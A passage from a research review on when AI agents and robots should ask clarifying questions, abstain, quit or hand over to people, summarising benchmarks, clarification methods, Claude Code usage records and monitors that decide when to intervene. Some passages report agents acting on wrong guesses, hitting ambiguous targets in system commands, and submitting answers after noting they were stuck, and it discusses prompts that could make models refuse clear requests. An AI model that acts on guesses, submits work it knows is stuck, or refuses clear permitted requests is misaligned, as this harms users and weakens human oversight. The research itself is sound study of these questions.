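The last version gave the best balance of speed and accuracy, but the guarantee doesn't cover it. The first two also exceeded their nominal false-alarm rates, probably because the tests included objects and positions that the calibration runs lacked. Averaged over failures and successes, FIPER's accuracy was 78%, compared with 69% for the best earlier method. FIPER's accuracy ranged from 66% for sorting to 96% for pushing the chair. The researchers chose each method's threshold type and time-window length by its results on these same tasks, so all the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

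After a robot raises an alarm, a person could help in different ways, such as choosing between two grasps with one word or steering the arm with a joystick for a minute. *REALM* (Hagenow and Shah, 2025) estimates the value of different kinds of help from the policy's uncertainty about its movements, and penalises those that demand more from the person. It measures uncertainty as differential entropy, a version of entropy for continuous quantities. For a bell-shaped distribution, help that halves the spread lowers the entropy by ln 2, or about 0.69. In the paper's user study, robots with uncertain behaviour could complete tasks with little human feedback.

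Reducing entropy doesn't necessarily improve the outcome. A person who picks one of two equally good grasps also reduces entropy by 0.69, but the robot would have succeeded without her.

### Whether newer models hold back

Models that can interpret images now do much of the high-level planning, and they rarely ask questions unless their prompts encourage it. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested six of these models on 6,069 instructions that a robot shouldn't carry out as given, paired with 1,250 photographs from robotics datasets. Some instructions refer to an object that isn't there, some are ambiguous, and others are impossible, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup. The models only wrote plans, which were not carried out by a robot.

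Gemini 2.5 Flash held back most often, on 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model built for robots, did so on 16.5%, and Qwen 3.5 27B on 9.2%. Larger versions of GPT-5.4 did no better than smaller ones, and more reasoning made the model hold back less. GPT-5.4's most common error, with 964 cases, was picking one of several possible targets without asking. In another 188 errors, it proposed a physical test, such as squeezing an object, to compensate for a sense it lacked.

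Across the six models, the rate was 41.3% when the object was missing and 2.6% when several objects fitted the description. The second figure is hard to interpret because the benchmark selects objects whose visible features don't single out one target, and these objects can be identical. If someone asks for a wooden block and any block would do, taking the nearest one is right, but the benchmark counts it as a failure to abstain.

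A similar problem occurs in *embodied question answering*, in which an agent explores a building to answer a question. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) found that agents facing unanswerable or underspecified questions sometimes gave up too early and sometimes kept searching long after it was useful.

In Yeke and colleagues' tests on 1,000 of the instructions, adding an explicit policy on when to abstain and one example of each category to the prompt raised the abstention rate from 18.2% to 93.6% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 and from 15.4% to 88.6% for GPT-5.4 Mini. The low rates without these additions therefore don't show that the models can't recognise a bad instruction. But every instruction in the benchmark calls for abstention, so a robot that refused everything would score 100%. The tests don't measure how often the new prompt would make a robot question a clear request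 to pick up an apple.

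## Software agents that can ask a user

A software agent can have little uncertainty about how to carry out a request even when it is unclear what the user wants. Suppose a customer with two subscriptions writes, "Cancel my subscription," and the service lets her pause either one or end it permanently. The agent can identify which function to call and what arguments it takes. If it assumes she wants to end the older subscription, its likelihood score and the agreement among its sampled calls may both be very high, even though she may have wanted something else.

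The customer usually can't resolve an agent's doubt about which function to call. An agent that can ask questions therefore needs an estimate of how unclear the request is, separate from its confidence in the next action.

### Uncertainty over the arguments of a call

Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, attach uncertainty to the arguments of a tool call. A tool's definition lists its arguments and often the values each can take. A language model proposes candidate calls and marks every argument that the request leaves open as unknown. A known argument has a certainty p of 1, and an unknown one with n possible values has a certainty of 1/n. If the possible values are unlimited, p is close to zero. The certainty of a call c is the product over its arguments:

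π(c) = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₘ

In one of Suri and colleagues' examples, a user asks an assistant to call "Alex from work". Two contacts are named Alex, but only one has a work number, so the assistant can call without asking. An assistant that relied only on the wording would ask which Alex the user meant. The user also wants to text Maya, who has a home number and a work number. The wording seems clear, but the phone number argument has two possible values, so the assistant asks which to use.

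If no candidate call is certain enough, a language model writes several possible questions. The system gives each question q an expected value of perfect information (EVPI), which is how much the answer should raise the certainty of the best call:

EVPI(q) = E[max π(c) after the answer] − max π(c) now

The agent then subtracts from each question's value a penalty that grows each time it asks about the same argument again. It asks the question with the highest remaining value, and stops asking when that value falls below a set fraction of the agent's certainty in the best call.

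Suppose a customer wants a flight "next Friday", which could mean either of two dates, and hasn't chosen among three fare classes. Each combination has a certainty of 1/2 × 1/3, or 0.17. Asking about the date raises this to 0.33, and asking about the fare class raises it to 0.50, so the agent asks about the fare class first. If the customer will answer only one question, the agent should probably ask about the date instead, because a ticket for the wrong day is useless. The formula treats all wrong calls as equally bad and all possible values as equally likely. An engineer could replace these assumptions with estimated losses and data on past customers' choices.

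Suri and colleagues tested the method with a simulated user on requests about documents, vehicles, stocks, travel and files. On ambiguous requests, it covered 7% to 39% more of what the user wanted than the methods they compared it with, and it asked 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions. The language model still decides which arguments are unknown, so the method doesn't separate what the user wants from what the model predicts as cleanly as they describe. If the model fills in the wrong Friday instead of marking the date as unknown, the method gives that date a certainty of 1 and the agent doesn't ask about it.

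### Two statements of confidence

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) separates uncertainty about the request from uncertainty about the action by prompting the model for each. At every step, the model first outputs its request uncertainty, which is 0 if the request specifies everything, 0.5 if it leaves at least one preference open, and 1 if critical details are missing. It then chooses an action and outputs its confidence in that action. If the request uncertainty is at least 0.5, the agent has to ask the user for clarification.

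Matsnev took shopping tasks from WebShop and household tasks from ALFWorld and removed details from half of them. Five models each attempted 100 tasks of each kind. He scored their decisions to ask by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Among the tasks where the agent asked a question, precision is the share where the request was unclear. Recall is the share of unclear tasks where the agent asked. The average F1 was 0.68 on the household tasks and 0.46 on the shopping tasks, about 0.28 higher than with a single confidence score.

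The improved scores are less impressive when compared with simple baselines. An agent that asked on every task would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. On the shopping tasks, only GLM-4.7 beat that F1, with 0.76. The models correctly decided whether to ask on 68% of household tasks and 49% of shopping tasks, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Two separate statements work better than one, but most of these models still couldn't reliably recognise an incomplete shopping request.

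The models also used the scale differently. When Matsnev raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 on the household tasks, GPT-5.1's F1 fell from 0.64 to 0.07, while DeepSeek's rose from 0.72 to 0.88.

The extra question may also distract the model. Across Matsnev's five benchmarks, the success rate was 28.6% with the simplest prompt and 27.0% with the two statements, though with 2,500 runs per method, this difference could be due to chance. In some failed runs, the model had reasoned at length about whether the request was clear and only briefly about what to do.

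### How much answers help a coding agent

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measures how much an agent gains from asking questions. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from Python projects, with tests that check each solution. GPT-4o shortened every issue, removing details such as error messages and code. An agent then worked from the full issue, the short version alone, or the short version with a chance to question GPT-4o, which played the person who wrote the issue.

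Asking questions improved the results of all six models, by up to 74% over working from the short version of the issues alone. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on the full issues, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own. But the prompt in this experiment required the agents to ask, and without such an instruction they almost never did.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues separately tested whether agents could tell full issues from shortened ones. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 did this well, with 89% and 84% accuracy. The agents also differed in how they used the users' answers. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes learned from the user which files to change and then searched the code for them anyway. All of these models are now old, and the shortened issues contained fewer technical details than the incomplete issues real people write.

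Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume*, used a second agent to notice gaps by reading the record of the run while the main agent edited the code. On shortened SWE-bench issues, this pair solved 69.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask. According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a summary of the study, an agent that couldn't ask solved 54.8%, and one with the full issues solved 70.4%.

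The pair asked questions on 68.8% of the issues. On the rest, it solved 76.9%, about the same as the 77.6% solved by the agent that couldn't ask. The totals imply that on the issues where the pair did ask, it solved 66.0%, compared with about 44.5% for the agent that couldn't ask. The pair therefore asked mainly where answers helped. With Kimi K2.6 instead of Claude as the model, the pair had the same overall success rate but asked on 87% of issues and averaged 8.7 questions, compared with 3.1 with Claude.

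An early summary of the study called this well-calibrated uncertainty. The revised summary calls it well-calibrated "information-seeking behavior", which is more accurate because the results show when the agents asked, not how well they estimated their chance of being wrong.

The timing of an answer also affects how useful it is. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) supplied missing information at different points in a run. For coding agents that lacked details about a task's input, the success rate over three attempts fell from 100% when the details arrived early to 75% when they arrived near the end. By then an agent has chosen which files to change and how to test them, so it has to redo more of its work. This may partly explain why Edwards and Schuster's pair did better than the single agent. The pair asked 85% of its questions in the early and middle stages of the run, while the single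 agent asked 44% late in the run.

### Gaps that appear during the work

Often nobody notices that a detail is missing until the work is under way. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), has 300 tasks built around such gaps, half programming tasks and half database queries. Each has three to five "blockers", which are missing, ambiguous or contradictory pieces of information that the agent can't work out for itself. One database task, for example, is to count the "quick pit stops" in motor races, with no definition of "quick". In a check on the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description.

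The agent can send questions to a simulated person. A language model compares each question with the list of blockers and returns the stored answer if the question is about one of them. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". In the table, a task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Tasks | Model | Solved with all information | Solved when the agent must ask | Blockers resolved | Relevant questions |
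|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| Programming | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |
| Programming | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| Programming | GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| Programming | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% |

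Success is low partly because an agent has to resolve every blocker to solve a task, and tasks have 3.8 blockers on average. If an agent had a 61% chance of resolving each one, independently of the others, it would resolve all of them in about 15% of attempts. At least one of three attempts would then succeed about 40% of the time, close to Claude's 39%.

The models failed for different reasons. The GPT models seldom noticed missing information, and they went ahead with wrong assumptions. Gemini asked many database questions that were too broad. Claude often recognised that it lacked information but didn't act on this. On the programming tasks, no model resolved more than 36% of the blockers. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned so much about common programming practice that they fill a gap with the usual choice instead of noticing it.

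### Current models and client projects

Newer models do well at questioning a client when instructed to. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks based on real software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent first asks a simulated client any number of questions, then builds the software without further help. A task counts as solved only if the software passes every test.

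GPT-6 Astra solved 67% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 60%. The other six models solved between 39% and 57%. With 100 tasks per model, the order of the top three could be chance. For two of the weaker models, Li, Wang and their co-authors also varied what the agent could learn:

| Model | No questions | Questions to the client | All requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|
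| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions therefore closed between half and two-thirds of the gap, and misunderstanding accounted for some of the rest. In a separate run, each agent answered questions about what the client wanted. Depending on the model, the agent was wrong on 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained.

These results are consistent with the low scores in Trinh and colleagues' tests. SWE-Clar instructs the agent to clarify critical details and doesn't penalize needless questions, so it doesn't show whether an agent would notice missing details on its own. *CONTRA* (2026), which looks for questions whose answers would change what a program does, tested agents built on GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and other recent models. It reports that methods which let the model decide whether to ask, including Edwards and Schuster's,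 often miss necessary questions.

### Training agents to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained a model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. The model received 0.3 points for each question that targeted a new blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the run, it received up to one more point, depending on the share of blockers it had found. Leaving aside that final reward, a question is worth asking if

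0.3p − 0.1(1 − p) > 0

where p is the chance that it targets a new blocker. This is true when p is above 0.25. The final reward lowers that limit further, so the training encourages the model to ask even when a question is more likely than not to be irrelevant. An engineer whose users dislike interruptions would need a larger penalty.

After training on 120 tasks, the model resolved more blockers, asked a larger share of relevant questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks, and vice versa. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill. That may be right, but they tested the model on only 30 tasks of each kind, and both kinds used the same simulated person and the same types of blocker.

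Suri and colleagues used their uncertainty measure as a training signal and tested the result on When2Call. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this benchmark as a test of whether a model correctly chooses to answer directly, call a tool, ask a follow-up question or admit that its tools can't do the job. Training with the uncertainty measure raised accuracy from 36.5% to 65.2% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 36.7% to 62.9% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

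*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* rewards questions that reduce uncertainty about the user's goal, because a question can sound fluent and polite without helping. *Asking What Matters* (2026) also uses rewards to improve questions about incomplete software tasks, and aims to reduce the burden on users. A reward for reducing uncertainty can still favour trivial questions, such as what colour a button should be when any colour would do.

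### Quitting a risky task

When a question can't help, because the user is away or the request is impossible, the agent can quit and explain why. Chow's rule gives the threshold for quitting, where the loss from abstaining is the loss from leaving the task undone. If deleting the wrong files has a loss of 100 and leaving old files in place has a loss of 5, the agent should quit when its risk of error is above 5%.

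Before its first irreversible step, an agent needs to decide whether to defer to the user. If it stops halfway through moving a company's records to a new database, the company may end up with two incomplete copies. The agent also has to make it clear to the user that it has quit, or she may assume it has finished.

An agent that recognises a problem may still not stop. Trinh and colleagues, who used a language model to classify failures, found that in 45% of the cases where Claude Opus 4.6 failed to follow the task's intent, it had stated in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. In these cases the agent had already expressed its doubt, so it needed a better rule for acting on it.

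Higher stakes don't reliably make agents more careful. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested versions of Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode on instructions for managing computer systems. It varied how clear the instruction was, how clearly it identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. When the target was ambiguous, the agents often acted on the wrong one. Their behaviour changed only slightly when there were signs that a mistake would affect more systems. A deployed agent may therefore need an outside rule that makes it stop before high-risk commands.

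### Missed, needless and poor questions

An agent can fail to ask a necessary question, ask a needless one or ask a poor one, and most measures capture only some of these errors. Trinh and colleagues' Ask-F1 uses the same formula as Matsnev's F1 but counts individual questions. Precision is the share of questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that the agent resolves. Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent resolves four by asking 50 questions, four of which are relevant. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

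The measure gives the same weight to a missed question about a payment as to one about a file name. An agent can ask about one blocker five times in different words and still have perfect precision. A sensible question counts as irrelevant if its subject isn't on the list of blockers.

Matsnev's version records only whether the agent asked at any point in a task, so it measures whether the agent asks when it should, but not whether it asks the right question. For example, if a shopping request lacks a colour and the agent asks about the delivery date, the test counts this as a success, and the simulated user then reveals the complete request.

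*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) measures the quality of an agent's questions by the share of key questions it asks and the number of turns it takes. In one example, a user wants a program to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting and, if so, in which order. Qwen2.5-Coder first asked about the structure of the items and took three turns to get to the sorting order. CodeLlama-70B asked nothing and sorted the items by ID in ascending order. GPT-5 Coder's question is better because it states a likely interpretation and names the missing choice, so the user can answer in a few words.

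A good question helps little if the agent misunderstands the answer. SWE-Clar can detect such misunderstandings because it tests understanding separately. Across the nine models, the software passed the tests for 86% to 91% of the requirements that the agent had explained correctly, but for only 34% to 68% of those it had explained wrongly.

### What simulated users leave out

Nearly all of these experiments use a language model or a list of stored answers in place of a person. This makes the experiments repeatable, but the simulated user is more helpful than a real one. In Ambig-SWE, the simulated user has the complete issue and the names of the files that need changes. In Trinh and colleagues' benchmark, it returns the exact missing value. In SWE-Clar, a second model checks every reply for accuracy and completeness before the agent receives it.

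Real users may misunderstand a question, not know the answer or change their minds. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (2026) instructs its simulated user not to contradict or revoke earlier requirements. In the real conversations behind SWE-Clar where clients added requirements after their first request, on average 69% of the additions came in the first quarter of the conversation and the rest came later. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would miss requirements that the client hasn't thought of yet.

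A simulated user also never gets bored or annoyed, or starts approving everything unread, so these tests can't measure how many questions people will tolerate or whether their answers get worse as the questions add up. Checking the simulator against another model doesn't solve this. In ClarEval, the simulator and a language-model judge agreed on 193 of 200 decisions about whether a question hit its target, but a person might have answered those questions quite differently.

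In *Curiosity by Design* (2025), real users strongly preferred a coding assistant that asked about vague requests to one that answered immediately. This is good evidence that users welcome some questions, but it doesn't show that each question improved the code.

### Records of real use

Anthropic found in product records that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic attributes these differences to experienced users watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of checking every action in advance.

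Users also interrupted more often on harder tasks, though the agent's own questions increased faster. But on Anthropic's public interface, a person appeared to be involved in a smaller share of tool calls as tasks became more complex, falling from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex. Possible reasons are that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, and that experienced users bring the more complex tasks.

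Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. The agent took about five actions per prompt from a novice and 12 per prompt from an expert. This difference remained when Anthropic compared similar kinds of work, so experts may need fewer pauses because they give clearer instructions.

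Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission to run a command but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. A plan gives users a chance to correct what the agent is trying to do, which they usually know better than it does. The 97% is harder to interpret because most of the commands were probably safe, but Anthropic also suspects that many users approve them without reading. In August 2026, the company made an automatic check of each action the default for most individual and team plans, so later approval rates won't be directly comparable.

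None of these records can show whether a particular pause was needed, because they contain only what happened after the agent asked. Suppose an agent asks a user which of two approaches she prefers, and she picks the one it had recommended. The question may have wasted her time, or it may have been worth asking because the agent's choice would have been a mistake in a slightly different project.

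Missed questions are even harder to find, because an agent that guesses doesn't pause. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason users interrupted the agent, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Some of these interruptions probably followed a missed question, but others corrected mistakes that no question would have prevented. If the agent guesses wrong and the user doesn't notice, the session looks like a success. To find out whether a pause was needed, researchers would have to continue the session twice from the same point, once with the question and once without.

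## Experiments that intervene at each step and compare outcomes

In simulated environments that a program can reset, researchers can return a session to an earlier point and finish it both with and without help, which they can't do with a real customer's session.

A prediction of failure only describes what happens if the agent continues alone, so it can't replace an experiment that also measures what happens when someone intervenes. For example, two flight bookings may be equally likely to fail, but a clerk who takes over can fix only the one that the agent hasn't yet paid for.

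In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) returned an agent to an earlier state in ALFWorld's household tasks and tried three options: let it continue, hand the task to an expert planner, or quit. Where the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of states and quitting was best in 48%, but a threshold on risk would treat all of these states alike.

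### Trying help at every step

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, tested help at every step of a run except the last:

1. The agent completes a task without help, and the benchmark scores the result.
2. A program resets the environment and replays the recorded actions up to step t.
3. The program adds one message of help to the agent's input.
4. The agent finishes the task, and the benchmark scores the new result.

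The effect of the help is

Δ(t) = score with help at step t − score of the original run

They did this for 932 tasks from AppWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop with two agents, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B. The 1,864 original runs led to about 82,000 continuations, or 44 per run. The resulting dataset, which they call a stepwise outcome table, covers four kinds of help:

- **Reflection:** the agent's own model assesses its progress towards the goal.
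- **Critic:** the same model checks the work in a copy of the environment and suggests a corrected action, or adds nothing if it finds no fault.
- **Stronger model:** DeepSeek-V4-Flash chooses the next action, and the agent carries it out. Only this one counts as deferring.
- **Memory:** the agent's model reads the record along with a list of mistakes from other tasks, and suggests what to do next.

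Li, Duan and colleagues also computed 14 uncertainty scores at each step, including likelihood, entropy over tokens and P(True). They left out scores such as semantic entropy because these need several generations at every step. They therefore didn't test whether agreement among samples would be a better guide.

### Detecting a failing run and finding the right step

On completed AppWorld runs, a classifier combining the 14 scores separated failures from successes with an AUROC of up to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. Part of this performance may come from recognising hard tasks, since each agent attempted each task only once. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) warns that a high AUROC for coding agents can come from issue difficulty, model ability, or chance. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore compares successes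 and failures of the same model on the same task.

The scores that best detected failing runs were not the best at finding the steps where help worked. When Li, Duan and colleagues ranked the scores by each ability, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.12 for Gemma and −0.41 for Qwen. P(True) was among the weakest failure detectors for Gemma and worse than guessing for Qwen (AUROC 0.44). But within failed runs, it ranked the steps where help worked above the others more often than chance, for both agents and all four kinds of help. It was still a weak guide, since with memory-based help the median correlation between its ranking of the steps and their measured effects was 0.15.

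The best step for intervening also depends on the kind of help. Within a failed run, the rankings of steps for two different kinds of help were only weakly correlated (0.02 to 0.19).

Finding the agent's mistake doesn't show when help would work best either. In recoverable runs, the first step judged to be an error was in the last third of the run, while help worked best in the middle. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) reports a different pattern. Language models read failed runs from a simulated back office and chose one action to replace in each. Replacements in the middle of a run worked least well, while replacements at the final step succeeded 90% of the time. The two results may be compatible, because the models chose the final step mainly when the agent had left out one last action.

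### Harm to runs that would have succeeded

In AppWorld, every kind of help that Li, Duan and colleagues gave at a random step lowered the average score of runs that had succeeded without it. The largest average loss was 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen. Each task scores either 1 or 0, so a loss of 0.32 means that about a third of those runs failed when given help.

The help may not have caused all of this loss. A successful run already has the highest possible score, so random variation in a repeat can only lower it. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of continuations from a certain step. Repeating the run from that step without help lowers the score by 0.2 on average if the original run succeeded, and raises it by 0.8 if the original run failed. These changes could be mistaken for harm or rescue by the help.

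Canale and Soulis measured this variation. When they replayed failed runs from a random step with the agent's original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. They therefore treat such replays as a placebo and subtract their success rate from that of each intervention, using five continuations for each. The stepwise outcome table relies on single continuations, which are noisier. Zhang and colleagues checked the effect of averaging five repeats and found that it changed the best option in 3 of 72 ALFWorld states and 6 of 72 states from ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks. Single continuations were therefore usually enough to choose between continuing, handing over and quitting, but they may be less reliable for comparing messages with smaller effects.

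Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found in *The Intervention Paradox* that acting on a critic's alarms can do severe harm, even when the critic predicts failure with an AUROC of 0.94. After each alarm, the program either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning. On HotpotQA questions, this lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to at most 38.5%, while GLM-4.7 lost between zero and four percentage points. Nearly all the harm came from alarms in the first two steps, when the agent would have succeeded immediately. Even with perfect predictions, intervening would have raised success by only 4 to 8 points.

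The critic did help in ALFWorld, where the agents usually failed. In a pilot with Qwen-3-8B, intervening rescued about 12% of failing runs and ruined 56% of successful ones. With those rates of rescue and ruin, intervening helps only if more than 82% of runs would otherwise fail, and 89% did. In the full test, the success rate rose from 5.8% to 8.6%. Vasudev and colleagues compared separate runs with and without the critic, so chance differences between runs also affect their counts of rescued and ruined runs.

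By contrast, Canale and Soulis found that intervening did almost no harm. Five models each watched 87 runs and could replace one action before an irreversible step. They intervened in nearly all of the 62 failing runs, raising success by 31 to 46 percentage points. They also intervened in one to eight of the 25 successful runs, where the average effect was between zero and +0.8 points. The failing and successful runs were unusually easy to tell apart, because Canale and Soulis had kept only runs whose outcome usually recurred on replay. The supervising models also couldn't send the agent a message, whereas Li, Duan and colleagues' messages stayed in the agent's input and could mislead it later.

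### A monitor trained on measured effects

Li, Duan and colleagues used their table to train a monitor called Value of Steering. A regression model uses the 14 scores and the step number to estimate the effect of help at each step. One version of the monitor rolls a completed run back to the step with the highest estimate. The other intervenes during the run, at the first step whose estimate reaches a threshold. Both versions use memory-based help.

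The threshold comes from a harm budget, the share of successful runs that the monitor may disturb. For each successful training run, the program takes the highest estimate at any step. With 100 such runs and a budget of 10%, it sets the threshold so that about ten of these maximum values reach it. Li, Duan and colleagues chose the budget, between 5% and 30%, that scored best on the training runs. The budget limits disturbances rather than failures, so if a third of disturbed runs fail, a 10% budget makes about 3% of otherwise successful runs fail. The budget is a target that the monitor may exceed, because the final model differs slightly from those used to set the threshold.

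These are the average scores on test tasks, in percent:

| Tasks | Agent | No help | Monitor after the run | Monitor during the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Gemma | 69.0 | 73.4 | 73.6 |
| AppWorld | Qwen | 65.5 | 66.5 | 66.6 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma | 74.5 | 85.2 | 82.6 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen | 52.5 | 78.4 | 71.1 |
| WebShop | Gemma | 66.7 | 72.3 | 72.6 |
| WebShop | Qwen | 62.5 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

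The average gain is 7.8 points, but nearly half of the total comes from Qwen in ALFWorld. The other ten results average 4.9 points. The monitor also beat the best of five older uncertainty triggers in 11 of the 12 settings, by 2.9 points on average. One of the five was ReDAct, which defers uncertain steps to a stronger model.

Some of the gain comes from giving the agent a second chance. To measure this, Li, Duan and colleagues rewound runs to the same steps and let the agent continue without a message. Subtracting the effect of rewinding reduced Gemma's gain in ALFWorld from 10.7 points to 5.0 with the monitor applied after the run, and Qwen's gain in AppWorld from 1.1 points to −0.1 with the monitor applied during the run. The monitor still had the highest net gain in 10 of the 12 settings.

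Deferring one action to a stronger model helped less than giving the agent advice from a memory of past mistakes. Averaged over Gemma's six results, a monitor that used the stronger model gained 3.4 points, compared with 6.5 for memory-based advice. One good action may not be enough if the agent then continues alone. Choosing the kind of help at each step did no better overall than always using memory-based advice.

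### Which parts of the monitor matter

Li, Duan and colleagues also trained the monitor on other targets, using Gemma's AppWorld runs:

| What the monitor learns to predict | Score after the run | Score during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the run fails | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| Whether help improves the result | 70.8 | 72.1 |
| Whether the step is correct | 71.6 | 72.6 |
| The expected score without help | 71.4 | 72.1 |
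| The measured change in score | 73.4 | 73.6 |

A monitor trained to predict failure barely improved on the unaided score of 69.0 when it worked after the run. During the run, changing the training target changed the score by at most 1.5 points, less than the standard deviation of the monitor's score across test splits (1.8 points). The evidence for training on measured effects is therefore clearer when the monitor can compare all the steps of a completed run.

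Raising the harm budget to 100% reduced the gain in nine of the 12 settings, and intervening in every run lowered Qwen's performance in AppWorld by 9.9 points. Self-evaluation scores such as P(True) were the best single family in nine settings, but the monitor that used all 14 scores was never more than 1.2 points behind the best. Stated confidence was much less useful, because Gemma reported complete confidence at 86% of its steps.

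### Agreement and conflict with other replay studies

Zhang and colleagues also found that the training target affects regret, the utility lost compared with the best of the three options. With the same inputs, type of model and form of decision rule, changing the target from failure to the utility of handing over reduced regret from 0.51 to 0.09. Rescaling the agent's stated confidence cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left regret unchanged, because it didn't change the order of the states.

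They then tested their controller on 300 new ALFWorld tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over any task handed to it. A controller that used predicted failure handed over 48% of tasks, and 37% of all tasks succeeded. The controller trained on the outcomes of each option handed over 35%, and 45% succeeded. However, its average utility was only 0.03 higher than that of quitting immediately, because a failure lowered utility as much as a success raised it. The gains were also small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only help available was the same model checking its answer.

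Higher uncertainty can predict more benefit from extra computation in one setting and less in another. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, where extra computation included simulating several candidate actions before choosing one. On fact-checking tasks, the correlation between token entropy and the benefit of this computation was −0.16 for Phi-3.5 and +0.43 for Llama-3.1. Their method, DIAL, tries the extra computation at random steps to learn the direction of the relationship for each model and environment. It had the highest success rate, or tied for it, in 16 of 18 combinations. Reversing the learned direction lowered the success rate by 23 to 37 points in three of the six environments tested with Qwen3-4B.

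Learning from outcomes doesn't always prevent extra computation from lowering an agent's success rate. On the Plancraft tasks, DIAL with Qwen3-4B succeeded 23.3% of the time, compared with 29.8% without extra computation. Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that computation helps when an agent has several workable options and hurts when it lacks information. When they tested this on HotpotQA, giving the agent more evidence raised the correlation between entropy and the benefit of extra computation from −0.04 to 0.31, as predicted. They expected that taking evidence away would lower the correlation, but it rose to 0.12.

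A model that can explain a failure also can't always prevent it. In Canale and Soulis' tests, GPT-6.1 Sol's replacement actions raised success by 45 points when it had the information that a run had failed, but by 31 points when it monitored the same runs live. Its live interventions often came early and made the agent read a document, after which the agent could still make the same mistake.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) ran 128,340 continuations of simulated robot manipulation tasks, and counted stopping and resetting the robot as equivalent to ten typical successful runs. Under that assumption, even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would help only if it raised false alarms on no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. Standard measures of detection and timing favoured the real detectors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but in the 15 matching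 comparisons of overall loss, acting on their alarms was never clearly better than leaving the robot alone. Results also depended on what the robot could do after an alarm. Of 66 failed runs, 14 had a point from which continuing had at least an even chance of success, and adding a scripted recovery movement raised this to 34.

### Human helpers and irreversible environments

The helpers in all these experiments were models, planners or scripts, so the results may not apply to people. Replaying a run with a person is difficult because they remember the previous attempt.

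Once trained, a monitor that works during a run doesn't need to rewind anything, but its training data must come from an environment that a program can reset. This excludes real payments and messages. Li, Duan and colleagues also need new data for each benchmark, agent and kind of help.

Collecting fewer outcomes may make human helpers practical, since a travel clerk could take over a simulated booking 120 times but not 82,000 times. In a separate ALFWorld experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried both replanning and handing over at 240 training states, which took 480 extra continuations. Choosing the 120 continuations whose results their model predicted with the least certainty preserved 92% of the improvement, compared with 79% for 120 chosen without regard to uncertainty.

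## How deferral thresholds are set and checked

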